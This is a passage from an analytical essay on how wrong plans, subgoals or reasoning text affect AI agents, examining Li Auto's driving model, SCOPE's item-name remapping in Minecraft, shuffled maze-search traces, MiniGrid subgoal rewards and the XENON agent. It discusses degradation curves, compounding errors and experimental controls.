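A study from the carmaker Li Auto shows that an agent can fail badly with a wrong plan even though a similar agent does well without one. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes a camera image and an instruction such as "exit parking", writes out its reasoning about signs and lanes, and then gives a decision, such as turning right. The reasoning is a paragraph rather than a list of subgoals, but it similarly comes between observation and action.

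In one task, the model chooses directions in underground car parks. Lin and colleagues scored it on about 5,000 test cases with F1, a measure that combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. With its own reasoning, the model scored 72.14%. They then replaced its reasoning, whatever the image showed, with a fixed passage that describes a right-turn exit sign and concludes that the car should turn right. The score fell to 11.84%, although the image, the instruction and the network's parameters stayed the same.

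In another test, Lin and colleagues kept the model's own description of the scene and inverted only the direction words, changing "turn left" to "turn right". The score was 16.80%, which shows that the text largely controls the decision. They infer that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning and doesn't merely match words. The test can't establish that, because the altered text still contains "turn right" just before the decision, and a model that copied those words would fail just as badly.

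This model's score fell by 60.30 points under a wrong plan, but that doesn't show that it needed its reasoning. Lin and colleagues trained a model with the same architecture without any reasoning, and it scored 73.49%, which is 1.35 points more than the one that reasons. Another, which they trained to decide first and explain afterwards, scored 74.50%. If we split the drop in the same way as SCOPE's, missing reasoning accounts for minus 1.35 points and misdirection for 61.65.

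F1 is not quite a success rate, but treating it as one gives rough bounds on PN. With the fixed wrong passage as the baseline, PN is at least 0.84, the same lower bound as for SCOPE with a quarter of its names replaced. With the model trained without reasoning as the baseline, PN is between 0 and 0.37.

The result depends on how capable the model is. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with three starting models that had the same architecture. The weakest had learned only to connect images with text, the next had general training in driving scenes, and the strongest had further training on traffic signs and road markings.

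| Starting point | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Images and text only | 63.73% | 68.89% |
| General driving training | 70.40% | 69.13% |
| Further training on signs and markings | 73.49% | 72.14% |

Reasoning raised the weakest model's score by 5.16 points and lowered each of the others by a little over one point. Lin and colleagues replaced the reasoning only in the strongest model, so it is unclear how far the weakest model's score would have dropped if its reasoning had been replaced. SCOPE, which has 11 million parameters, may be more like the weakest model, since it also gained from having subgoals. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. When Lin and colleagues trained the strongest model on shorter reasoning that kept to the relevant signs, it scored 73.85%, slightly above the model without reasoning.

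The same kinds of wrong reasoning that ruined the choice between left and right had little effect on a second task, in which the model plots five points along a path to a target, such as a parked car. The unrelated passage increased the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. Inverting the direction words increased it to 1.88, though many of the passages in this task contain no direction words to invert.

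Lin and colleagues warn that their comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning during driving, because the models that reason first were also trained differently from those that decide first. They announce a test in which a model trained to reason first has to decide first, but report no driving scores for it. The closest substitute is a model trained on an equal mixture of the two orders. It scored 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it decided first. The parameters were the same in both cases, so a difference in training cannot explain the gap.

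The model that decides first also scored about one point higher than the one trained without reasoning, even though its reasoning comes too late to affect the decision. Lin and colleagues attribute the gain to what the network learned from the reasoning text in training. *TacitVLA* (2026) lists several other robot systems that train on reasoning text and act without generating it. Subgoals might likewise help some agents learn a task that they can later do without subgoals.

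### Agents already built to rely on a plan

However, if the decisions of the driving model that reasons first depend on its text, a mistake in that text can send the car the wrong way. This risk remains even if someone could have trained a different model.

Lin and colleagues measured that dependence by replacing the finished model's reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length. The log-probability of the correct direction fell by 1.81 on average, roughly a sixfold drop in probability. Replacing the camera image with a black frame lowered it by only 0.25. Padding, like an empty plan, may be unfamiliar to the model, so disruption could account for some of the drop. But padding lowered the log-probability by only 0.31 in the model trained on both orders, which suggests that training determines much of the dependence.

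SCOPE's trained employee probably depends on its subgoals even more, since it doesn't receive the final item separately. But that follows from SCOPE's design, and remapping adds little support for it because the remapped agents had trained on the wrong names. Remapping is more informative about the risk of using a language model to write training subgoals. If the model got a quarter of the item names wrong in the way Lu and colleagues tested, a developer would do better to train the agent without subgoals.

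## Did remapping break the plan's meaning, the reward or the completion check?

An item name in one of SCOPE's subgoals specifies what the employee should make. It also determines when the employee receives a reward, when the manager regains control and whether the manager's practice game advances. Lu and colleagues changed the names in the output of the function that divides the recordings, and this single change disrupted all four. Their agent may have failed because its plans had the wrong content. Or the plans may still have contained everything the employee needed, and the agent may have failed because its training only works when the names match.

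### What a single changed name disturbs

Suppose again that "six birch planks" becomes "six string" in the trapdoor plan, so that the employee learns conflicting things from imitation and practice. The remapping also causes problems beyond the employee.

If the trained employee still treats "string" as a code word for planks, it makes the planks the trapdoor requires. But the completion check returns 0, so the manager doesn't regain control and the employee must keep issuing commands until it reaches its step limit. It may use up the planks on something else, and the episode fails if the agent runs out of steps.

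The manager's world model is even stricter. If the employee misses the subgoal, the model returns the state from before the attempt, without the planks. In the real game, the planks would still be in the inventory, and the manager could go on to ask for a trapdoor. So practice in the world model doesn't show the manager that a code word can work, even where it would have worked in the game.

Renaming may also have changed how the recordings divide into segments. GPT-5's function returns only a list of inventory states, and Lu and colleagues define a segment as ending when the completion check returns 1 for its subgoal. They don't say whether they looked for these endpoints before or after the renaming. The segments stayed the same if they looked before, but if they looked after, they would not have found an endpoint for "six string", because the player in the trapdoor recording never holds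 any string.

The subgoal success rates suggest that the damage went well beyond the renamed items. With a quarter of the names replaced, the agent reached 29% of its subgoals. If about three-quarters of its subgoals still had the right name, then at least 46% of them had the right name and went unreached anyway. (This is rough, since the renamed items could have been unusually common ones, and even ordinary SCOPE misses some subgoals.)

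With every name replaced, the agent reached only 5%. If it had learned to fetch whatever the subgoal named, it would have done better, at least for items that a player can collect directly. Perhaps it still made planks when the subgoal named string, or perhaps most of the replacement items were unobtainable in the games where they came up. In either case, the agent was not efficiently carrying out a wrong plan.

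### A new name can carry the same information

Remapping the item names in a plan does not change the plan's meaning if the agent, the reward and the completion check all use the new mapping. Errors arise when the plan uses the new names but the reward or the completion check is still defined by the old ones.

If Lu and colleagues' fixed renaming is also one-to-one, it removes no information from the labels. Write $\sigma$ for the renaming. During imitation, the employee minimises

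$$-\sum \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, \sigma(\tilde{g}), I)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that an employee with parameters $\theta$ gives to the recorded command $a$, when the state is $s$, the renamed subgoal is $\sigma(\tilde{g})$ and the recipes are $I$. Since each new name stands for exactly one old name, it goes with the same recorded commands as before:

$$P(a \mid s, \sigma(\tilde{g}), I) = P(a \mid s, \tilde{g}, I)$$

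An ideal learner could therefore imitate the recordings equally well with either set of names. At p = 0.25, this holds only if the remapping shuffles names among the renamed items.

Even a one-to-one renaming removes a shortcut that a less-than-ideal learner could use. The trapdoor game's recipe list includes lines such as "craft 4 birch planks using 1 birch logs". With the real names, a network can learn one rule for every item, which is to find the recipe whose product matches the subgoal and copy it out as a command. This works even for items the network has rarely seen. After the renaming, it has to learn what each name stands for, one item at a time. SCOPE has nearly 500,000 recordings to learn from, which should be enough for planks but perhaps not for a rare banner. It is unclear how much SCOPE's networks copy in the first place. They compress their text input into 64 numbers before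 choosing an action, which must make word-for-word copying harder.

### Renaming the check as well

An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the completion check the same new names as the subgoals. The check would translate each subgoal back before it looked at the inventory:

$$f_\sigma(s, \sigma(\tilde{g})) = f(s, \tilde{g})$$

$f$ is the original check and $f_\sigma$ is the renamed one. When the manager proposes "six string", the employee makes its planks, the check returns 1, and the employee earns its reward. Control returns to the manager on time, and the world model keeps the planks. The plan would still look just as wrong to a human reader, but every part of the training would give it the same meaning. This control condition would also remove the doubt about whether Lu and colleagues renamed the final item, because the check would translate that name too.

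The possible explanations for the collapse at p = 1 predict different results:

| Main cause of the collapse | Success when subgoals and check share the new names |
|---|---|
| The check no longer matches the subgoals | Close to the original 0.56 |
| The employee can't copy names into commands | Well below 0.56, and worst for rare items |
| The renaming gave several items the same name | Low for tasks that involve those items, even if the check tests for the original item |

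Lu and colleagues could reply that they count a subgoal's match with the check as part of its alignment with the environment. If so, a score near 0.56 would support their main claim, since restoring the match would have restored the success. But it would count against their other claim, that misaligned subgoals "actively mislead the agent", because plans with equally wrong names would have done almost no harm. In that case, the harm in SCOPE must have come from rewarding the employee for the wrong items.

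### Agents that learn from scrambled names

The closest test is in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022). One of its systems, L-AMIGo, has a teacher that proposes goals in words and a student that learns to reach them. The researchers replaced each message with an arbitrary code that always stood for the same message. The student still did well with the codes, but real language improved the overall score by 0.20, or 32%, which implies a rise from about 0.63 to 0.83. For a second system, L-NovelD, which uses language to judge how new a situation is, the codes made no significant difference.

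If SCOPE lost the same proportion under a consistent renaming, its success rate would fall from 0.56 to about 0.42, a real loss but much smaller than a fall to 0.02.

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) scrambled text more thoroughly in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*. They trained agents on 12 text adventure games, including Zork I, in which a player reads descriptions like "You are in the living room" and responds with commands like "move rug". In one version, they replaced every description and command with its own fixed random vector, so even two sentences that differed by a single word had unrelated vectors.

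The agent with scrambled text averaged 25% of the available points by the end of training, and the agent with real text averaged 21%. The scrambled agent scored lower on only one game, Zork I, and almost doubled the other agent's score on a game called Pentari. Cutting the descriptions down to the name of the location lowered the average to 12%. So these agents needed text that distinguished one situation from another, but its meaning hardly affected their scores.

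Yao and colleagues trained and tested each agent on the same game, so it could memorise which choices led to reward. It also chose from a list of valid commands instead of writing its own. SCOPE's employee writes its own commands and faces recipe lists that change from game to game, which gives the real names more of an advantage. Still, item names recur across hundreds of thousands of recordings, and a small network can memorise a lot of vocabulary from them. The networks in both studies are also small and recurrent and learned their words from games, so they had no prior knowledge of planks or rugs for remapping to remove.

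Large language models do have such knowledge. Researchers often test how much they rely on it with Mystery Blocksworld, which changes the names in a classic block-stacking puzzle but keeps the rules. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) uses a version modelled on a 2023 dataset and distinguishes deceptive names from non-specific ones. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses meaningless symbols, so that "stack" becomes "act3" and "on" becomes "pred7".

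Older models did very badly on planning tasks with obscured names. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks from a planning competition with ordinary names and none with obscured names. GPT-5 solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with obscured ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed only a modest gap, though it wrote far more reasoning on the obscured tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Conventional planning programs got identical results with both sets of names because they use only the rules.

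Mystery Blocksworld differs from SCOPE's test because it renames the world, whereas SCOPE left the world unchanged and remapped the plan so that the two disagreed. In Mystery Blocksworld, the rules, starting position, goal and correct answer all use the new names, so they remain consistent, and a model can even copy "act3" from the rules into its plan. The drop in a model's score therefore measures how much it relied on familiar words.

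*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined the internal vectors of a model solving renamed puzzles. In an exploratory test, the researchers swapped the vectors for different actions, for example replacing the one for stacking a block with the one for picking it up. Swaps lowered accuracy in the middle layers and raised it in the earliest layers. The researchers suggest that swaps lower accuracy once the model has formed a separate representation for each action. However, swaps in late layers also raised accuracy, and the test covered only a few layers and sets of names.

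### What retraining can and can't repair

A network that trains on altered data can usually adjust to it, so an intervention during training often does less harm than the same one at run time. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this difference in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier scored 76.68% on intact photographs, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant average value. New classifiers trained from scratch on the altered photographs scored 63.53%.

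The finished classifier lost 76 percentage points, but only about 13 of them were due to missing information that a new classifier needed. The rest came from showing a network pictures unlike any in its training. Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a method, called remove-and-retrain, for testing techniques meant to identify the most important pixels. Three common techniques looked effective when the researchers deleted the chosen pixels without retraining, but with retraining, deleting those pixels did less harm than deleting random ones.

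Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different network from the one whose behaviour they wanted to explain, and that the new network may learn to use information the original ignored. If two features carry the same information, deleting one may do no harm after retraining, even if the original network relied entirely on that one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the method has a persistent bias connected with blurriness, and recommends caution.

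For SCOPE, the equivalent of remove-and-retrain is the agent Lu and colleagues trained without subgoals, which reached 0.28. The remapped agent was also retrained, but it couldn't fully adjust because only part of its training had changed. According to Hooker and colleagues, a replacement value is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way. In SCOPE, the unchanged completion check hindered that learning.

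In a run-time version of the experiment, the experimenter would take the normally trained SCOPE agent and replace a subgoal during play, giving the employee "six string" instead of "six birch planks". The employee would have learned from correct labels and correct rewards, so any failure would come from what it did with the wrong subgoal, or from the delay before the manager regained control. Unfamiliar input would be less of a problem than with the photographs, because the employee has been given string as a real subgoal in other games. This test would show how the finished agent uses its subgoals, whereas Lu and colleagues' test shows what kind of agent results from training with bad subgoals.

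### Models that learn well from the wrong reasoning

Wrong intermediate steps in the training data don't always do harm. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Before giving its path, each model wrote a trace, a step-by-step record of a search through the maze. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, so the researchers could use a program to check every step of a model's own traces.

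They then shuffled the traces among the training problems. Each problem kept its correct path but was paired with the trace of a search through a different maze, with a different start and goal, so the trace didn't help solve it. Each model trained on 500,000 examples, and the table shows how often its paths were valid.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces | Shuffled traces |
|---|---|---|---|
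| Without loops | Same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Long corridors | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Models trained on shuffled traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, or better. A model trained on loop-free mazes without traces solved only 10.0% of such mazes, so writing out some trace helped a lot, even though its content was irrelevant. The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace for a problem they solved. Valmeekam and colleagues found largely similar results when they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters.

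SCOPE did worse with wrong subgoals than with none, the opposite order from the maze model. One reason may be that the maze model has the whole maze, the start and the goal in its context, and can learn to ignore a useless trace. SCOPE's employee receives the final item only as a subgoal, so it can't ignore its subgoals without losing that information.

A wrong subgoal also makes SCOPE's employee waste steps in the game and fill its inventory with items it doesn't need, whereas a wrong trace only adds text to the maze model's output, because no action follows from it.

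The most telling difference between the two systems is what their training rewards. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models further with reinforcement learning to increase the number of correct solutions. On loop-free mazes, the model with shuffled traces rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, and the one with correct traces rose from 79.9% to 89.6%. The model with shuffled traces improved even though its traces were irrelevant, because the reward didn't depend on them. SCOPE's training rewards the employee for reaching the subgoal itself, so a wrong subgoal directly teaches it the wrong behaviour.

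Consistency seems to matter as well. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 examples, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the traces. Shuffling a few lowered accuracy, but as they shuffled more, accuracy recovered and eventually matched or passed that of the model trained on correct traces. They conclude that models benefit from consistent traces, whether or not the traces are correct. Even at p = 1, SCOPE's training is inconsistent in a different way, because the same name has one meaning in imitation and another in the reward.

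### Subgoals as instructions and as rewards

Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues (2024), in *Words as Beacons*, separated two of the roles that remapping changes together. Their agents play MiniGrid, a set of small worlds in which they explore rooms, pick up keys and open doors. A language model sees the whole layout at the start and lists subgoals such as fetching a particular key. The agent sees only a small area in front of it. It receives the current subgoal as part of its observation, and a bonus when it gets there:

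$$r_t = r_t^e + \alpha\, r_t^g, \qquad r_t^g = 1 - \frac{t_g}{t_{max}}$$

Here $r_t^e$ is the reward for the task itself, $r_t^g$ is the bonus for a subgoal, $t_g$ is the number of steps the agent took to reach it, and $t_{max}$ is the number of steps allowed in an episode. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2, so an agent that reached a subgoal in a quarter of the allowed steps earned 0.15. With this help, the agents learned up to 200 times faster than agents trained with earlier methods, including L-AMIGo.

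Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues then removed one role of the subgoals at a time in six of these worlds. When the agent could see its subgoals but earned no bonus for reaching them, it learned only the two worlds where the task reward was close enough to find without help. When it earned the bonus but couldn't see the subgoals, it performed well and learned about as fast as the full system.

The subgoals in these worlds therefore helped mainly as rewards, which makes it more plausible that SCOPE's collapse came from rewarding the wrong states. But unlike the MiniGrid agents, SCOPE's employee first imitates recordings, so it can learn what a subgoal means without any reward.

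The MiniGrid agents also tolerated some wrong subgoals. Asking a language model for new subgoals in every episode would have been too slow, so Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues measured how often each model made mistakes, such as naming the wrong object, and inserted similar ones during training. In one large world, the agent learned fastest with simulated mistakes from DeepSeek, the least accurate of the three models in that world. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek's wrong subgoals were often closer to the agent and gave it easy early rewards for following instructions.

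These mistakes varied from episode to episode, and the agent always had the task reward to correct it. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues kept $\alpha$ low because a high value made the agent depend too much on the accuracy of its subgoals. SCOPE's employee lacks this protection, since its reward in practice comes entirely from the completion check and the errors in its subgoals are the same in every game.

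An agent that never sees its subgoals does not need the language model after training. In the harder MiniGrid worlds, such an agent could not learn the task without the bonus, but once trained, it plays without subgoals, so an experimenter has none to remap.

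## What can the shape of a degradation curve show?

Lu and colleagues trained agents at four remapping rates, rather than only with correct subgoals (p = 0) and with every item name replaced (p = 1). Their results therefore form a degradation curve, which plots success against the amount of corruption. Ultimate success fell from 0.56 at p = 0 to 0.09 at p = 0.25, and to 0.02 by p = 1.

### What the extra rates rule out

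With only two agents, an accident could explain the difference. Training is partly random, so one run may go badly by chance. The code that swaps the names might also have a bug that damages something else, such as the format of the subgoals.

Testing more rates makes such accidents less likely. If p had no effect and the four agents differed only by luck, they would finish in the expected order one time in 24. A coding mistake that takes effect whenever the swapping code runs would do about as much damage at p = 0.25 as at p = 1. Epidemiologists reason similarly that coincidence is unlikely to explain why heavy smokers get lung cancer more often than light smokers.

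But anything that grows with p will make success fall steadily. As p rises in SCOPE, the plans contain more wrong names, the completion check rewards the employee for more of the wrong items, and the employee can copy fewer names from the recipe list into its commands. All three would lower the curve, so testing more rates would not show which one is responsible.

SCOPE's success rate doesn't fall very steadily either. It drops by 0.47 between p = 0 and p = 0.25, then by 0.07 over the rest of the curve. A large fixed drop from any remapping at all, followed by a small further loss, would fit these numbers about as well as damage that builds up with each wrong name. Lu and colleagues tested no rate between 0 and 0.25, where the two explanations differ most.

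### How wrong names compound

Lu and colleagues don't fit a model to their curve. The following calculation, which is not theirs, shows how much of the steepness could come from task length.

Suppose that a task needs n different item names, that remapping replaces each one independently with probability p, and that a single wrong name ruins the episode. The agent then succeeds only if all n names survive and it would have succeeded with ordinary subgoals anyway:

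$$S(p) = 0.56\,(1-p)^n$$

The table gives predicted success for tasks of different lengths. The last column describes a less dependent agent, for which each wrong name has only a 50% chance of ruining the episode.

| Remapping rate | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 6 | n = 6, half as dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
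| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The agents with n = 1, n = 3 and n = 6 all depend completely on their subgoals. But the n = 1 agent, which needs only one name, still succeeds 42% of the time at p = 0.25, and an experimenter who saw only that result might conclude that it hardly used its subgoals. The n = 6 agent, which needs six names, looks far more dependent only because its tasks are longer.

Agents that differ in dependence can also have nearly the same curve. The curve for the half-dependent agent on tasks that need six names is never more than about three percentage points from the curve for the fully dependent agent on tasks that need three. Steepness therefore can't measure how much an agent depends on its subgoals unless the experimenter also knows how long the tasks are. Plotting a separate curve for each task length would help, because at p = 0.25 the fully dependent agent loses a quarter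 of its success for each name that a task needs, while the half-dependent agent loses an eighth.

For SCOPE, the n that matches the observed 0.09 is

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.09/0.56)}{\ln 0.75} \approx 6.4$$

If that were right, success would be about 0.40 at p = 0.05 and 0.29 at p = 0.10, and SCOPE would lose its whole advantage over the agent without subgoals once about one name in ten was wrong. If any remapping instead caused a large fixed drop, success would be around 0.1 even at p = 0.05, so training one more agent at that rate could distinguish the two explanations.

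### Do the tasks contain that many names?

Lu and colleagues print GPT-5's subgoals for five sample tasks. The birch trapdoor, the birch button and the black terracotta need three names each, the pink banner needs five and the crossbow needs six. These tasks average four names, well below 6.4.

If the test tasks had the same mixture of lengths, the model would predict a success rate of 0.19 at p = 0.25, about twice the rate Lu and colleagues observed. The prediction rises to 0.25 if they never renamed the final item, because each task then has one fewer name that could be changed. It would probably be higher still if the calculation accounted for SCOPE's better performance on short tasks. These estimates rest on only five examples, and the test tasks may be longer.

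If they aren't longer, a wrong name must do harm in tasks that don't contain it. The subgoal success rate also suggests this, since the agent at p = 0.25 seems to have missed many subgoals whose names were correct. The model leaves out this harm because it assumes that the agent plays as well as ordinary SCOPE whenever all of a task's names are correct, even though the agent's networks have learned from wrong labels and rewards in other games.

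The model also fails at the other end of the curve. With n = 6.4, it predicts a success rate of 0.7% at p = 0.5 and 0% at p = 1, but the agent completed 2% of its tasks when every name was wrong.

Tasks of mixed length would explain part of this. Suppose that a quarter of SCOPE's ordinary successes come from tasks with three names and the rest from tasks with nine. Predicted success at p = 0.25 is still 0.09, but at p = 0.5 it is 0.018, because some short tasks still succeed when nearly all the long ones fail. A mixture therefore gives a curve that drops quickly and then flattens out. At p = 1, though, no name is left unchanged in any task, so predicted success is still zero.

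The remaining 2% must come from tasks that the agent can complete whatever its subgoals are. The agent might find the right commands because it learned them by imitation, or the recipe list might make the target obvious. If Lu and colleagues did not remap the names of the final items, some tasks would also be short enough to complete from the last subgoal alone. Adding a fixed 2% of such tasks to the model raises the n that fits the result at p = 0.25 to 7.1 and changes the prediction at p = 0.5 to 0.024. That prediction is possible, since the success rate at p = 0.5 lies between 0.02 and 0.09. But a model with an adjustable chain length and floor can fit almost any curve that has so few points.

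### Is lower subgoal success enough to explain the fall?

Success can also fall without any wrong names, as it did when Lu and colleagues used partly trained employees. They plotted ultimate success against subgoal success and describe the effect as "like a value raised to a power". If the agent has to reach m subgoals in a row, each with probability s, it completes the task with probability

$$U = s^m$$

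An employee that reaches each of four subgoals about 87% of the time completes 56% of its tasks. If it reaches each one 55% of the time, it completes 9%. Wrong names could therefore have caused SCOPE's fall in success by making the employee moderately worse at every step, much as stopping its training early would have done.

The reported subgoal success at p = 0.25 was much lower than that, at 0.29. At that rate, an agent would complete only 2.4% of tasks with three subgoals and 0.7% of tasks with four. The remapped agent completed 9%. The relative gap is wider at p = 1, where an agent with a subgoal success of 0.05 would complete about one in 8,000 tasks with three subgoals, but the remapped agent completed one in 50. Lower subgoal success is therefore more than enough to explain the fall, but it doesn't explain why the agent completed more tasks than these rates predict.

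One reason may be that missing a subgoal no longer means making no progress. An employee that makes planks under the subgoal "six string" still gets closer to the trapdoor. The agent's successes may also have been concentrated in some tasks. If it reached every subgoal in 9% of its tasks and 22% of the subgoals in the others, its overall subgoal success would be 0.29 and its ultimate success at least 0.09. Finally, if repeated proposals are counted separately, a manager that keeps proposing a subgoal the employee can't reach adds a miss each time. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they count them this way.

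There is also an error in the other direction, because collecting six useless pieces of string counts as a subgoal success. Subgoal success therefore measures something different in the remapped agents than in the partly trained ones, even though the same function computes it for both. Lu and colleagues don't plot the two sets of agents together. Even if they did, and the remapped agents fell exactly on the other agents' curve, we would need to count how often each agent reached the original, correct subgoals before concluding that wrong names work only by weakening the employee.

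### One draw of wrong names

If Lu and colleagues scored each agent on all 1,000 of their test tasks, the standard error of a success rate S is

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{1000}}$$

which is 0.009 when S is 0.09. Chance in the choice of test tasks would then leave the true rate somewhere between about 0.07 and 0.11. The agent without subgoals, at 0.28, is more than ten standard errors away.

This error accounts only for variation between test tasks. The result at each remapping rate comes from a single draw of replacement names. Testing the agent on a thousand tasks shows very precisely how it does with that set of wrong names, but not how it would do with another set. Each point also comes from a separately trained agent, so random differences in training add to the variation.

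The five sample tasks show how much the draw can matter. GPT-5's subgoals for them contain 17 different item names, so replacing four is a remapping rate of about a quarter. If the four are birch logs, sticks, terracotta and string, all five plans contain a wrong name, because logs are in the plans for the trapdoor and the button, sticks are in those for the banner and the crossbow, and terracotta is in the fifth. If the four are string, iron ingots, warped planks and tripwire hooks, which appear only in the crossbow plan, the other four plans stay intact. Averaged over every possible draw of four names, 1.6 of the five plans stay intact.

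If a wrong name always ruined the task, and SCOPE otherwise succeeded 56% of the time, its success rate on these tasks could be anywhere from 0% to 45% at the same remapping rate, depending on which names were replaced. The full game has many more items, which should even out much of this variation. But a few items, such as sticks and planks, are used in many recipes, so replacing them does more damage than replacing banners and beds. A quarter of the names in the game's vocabulary may also make up much more or less than a quarter of the names in the subgoals.

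The result at p = 1 depends less on this kind of luck, because every item has a wrong name there and only the choice of replacements can vary. Success at p = 1 is also far below 0.28, so the finding that badly wrong subgoals do worse than none doesn't depend on the draw at p = 0.25. The more striking claim, that a quarter of the names is enough, does depend on that draw, as does any estimate of chain length, since 6.4 comes from that single point. Only repeated draws could show how much that estimate might change.

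Even the order of the points could depend on the draws. Lu and colleagues don't say whether the names they replaced at p = 0.25 were also replaced at p = 0.5. If they drew the names independently at each rate, a lucky draw at a higher rate could make the curve flatten or rise, with no change in how the agent uses its subgoals.

### A maze agent that tolerates a useless subgoal

Some agents gain a lot from subgoals and still do well when part of the plan is wrong. *STO-RL* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to steer a ball through a maze, using only recordings of earlier attempts. The subgoals were regions of the maze, which a language model marked out from a map and put in the order that the ball should pass through them.

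In the larger maze, the agent reached the goal in 55% of trials, compared with 17% for an agent that used the same learning method without subgoals. In a smaller, U-shaped maze, the figures were 68% and 24%.

Gu and colleagues then compared plans from four language models in the larger maze. Some of the plans contained one or two useless subgoals, such as a dead-end corridor in the upper right. They report that the agents remained "competitive", but give the success rates only in a plot. The plan they print for their default model, ChatGPT 5.0, includes the same dead end, so the agent probably reached its 55% with a partly wrong plan.

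Such a plan has one useless subgoal out of four or five, which is about the error rate of SCOPE's plans at p = 0.25, but the error is milder. In the two faulty plans that Gu and colleagues discuss in detail, the correct route still passes through the remaining regions in the right order (the first, second and fourth in one plan, and the first, third, fourth and fifth in the other). The dead end is an extra step that the agent can skip. Remapping "six birch planks" to "six string" adds a useless step and also removes a necessary one.

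The rewards are more forgiving too. Gu and colleagues give each state a potential that depends on the time and on the region:

$$\Phi(s_t) = -\frac{t}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{k_t}$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the maximum number of steps and $k_t$ is the number of the region. At each step the agent receives the ordinary reward plus the change in potential:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

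The discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. At step 100 of 500, moving from the second region into a dead end that the plan lists third raises the potential from about −0.100 to −0.067, so the agent earns a bonus of about 0.03. It loses about the same amount when it leaves. These gains and losses cancel over a whole episode, and Gu and colleagues prove that two successful routes of equal length earn the same total, whichever regions they visit. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, a shorter successful route always earns more than a longer one. A detour into the dead end therefore never increases the agent's total reward, although an agent that learns from limited data could still be drawn there for a while.

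SCOPE's employee keeps the reward it earns for collecting string. Two agents could thus depend equally on subgoals to learn a task but have very different degradation curves, because only one training method cancels the reward for a useless subgoal. Gu and colleagues' agent cannot correct a wrong subgoal, however, which they expect to limit it in more complex environments. They didn't increase the number of errors step by step, so it is unclear how many errors it would take for the agent's success to begin to fall.

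### A Minecraft agent that repairs its plans

A flat curve can also come from an agent that depends heavily on correct subgoals but corrects wrong ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, XENON, in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*. XENON keeps a graph of which items it needs for which others, and works backwards through it from the target to list its subgoals.

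A language model with 7 billion parameters supplies most of the first version of the graph. It named the right ingredients for only 23% of 75 items, and also got the quantities right for 8%. Some of the items it listed don't exist in the game.

XENON learns from failure which entries in its graph are wrong. It can try to mine, craft or smelt an item. If all three actions fail repeatedly, it treats the listed ingredients as wrong and uses those of the three most similarly named items it has already obtained. After more than three such revisions, it tries again with eight of every resource it has identified as useful. Once it obtains the item, it records what the game used up and corrects the graph.

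To test this, Lee and colleagues changed the rules of a text-only version of Minecraft without changing the agent's initial knowledge. This is the reverse of remapping, since it changes the world instead of the plan. They replaced required items, changed which action produces an item, or did both, at three levels of intensity. Each level added changes to those of the level below, so that a higher level could not turn out milder by chance because of which items were chosen. They repeated each experiment 15 times.

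The table shows the share of 67 items whose requirements the agent had exactly right after 3,000 steps, under the original rules and at the highest level of change.

| Version of the agent | Original rules | Changed items | Changed actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Language model revises the ingredients | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| No correction | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

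XENON still needs correct knowledge, even though its curve is flat at every level. Lee and colleagues also measured how often it obtained its target in a version of Minecraft with graphics. With the true graph, it succeeded on 75% of attempts at a group of items that need redstone, a mineral in the game. It never succeeded with the graph it had learned, because the program that controls its movements in that version could not gather enough resources for it to discover the right ingredients. For most other groups, the learned graph was much better than the initial one. In a simplified version of the agent, the learned graph raised success from 10% to 36% on iron items and from 26% to 59% on diamond items.

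The curve is flat because Lee and colleagues measured accuracy after XENON had time to repair its graph. In another experiment, they changed the rules halfway through a run and told the agent which items were affected, but not how. XENON relearned all seven altered items and recovered its near-perfect accuracy. Just after the change, seven entries in its graph would have been wrong, so the same agent can have a falling curve or a flat one depending on when the experimenter measures accuracy.

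Errors compound again in the agent without correction, but between items instead of within a task. Changing the ingredients of seven items lowered its accuracy from 0.46 to 0.13, a loss of about 22 items. An agent can confirm an item's ingredients only by obtaining the item, and it can't do that until it has all the items this one depends on. Lee and colleagues give the example of the stone and iron pickaxes. An agent with the wrong ingredients for these also fails to get every item that requires a pickaxe.

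### What each shape leaves open

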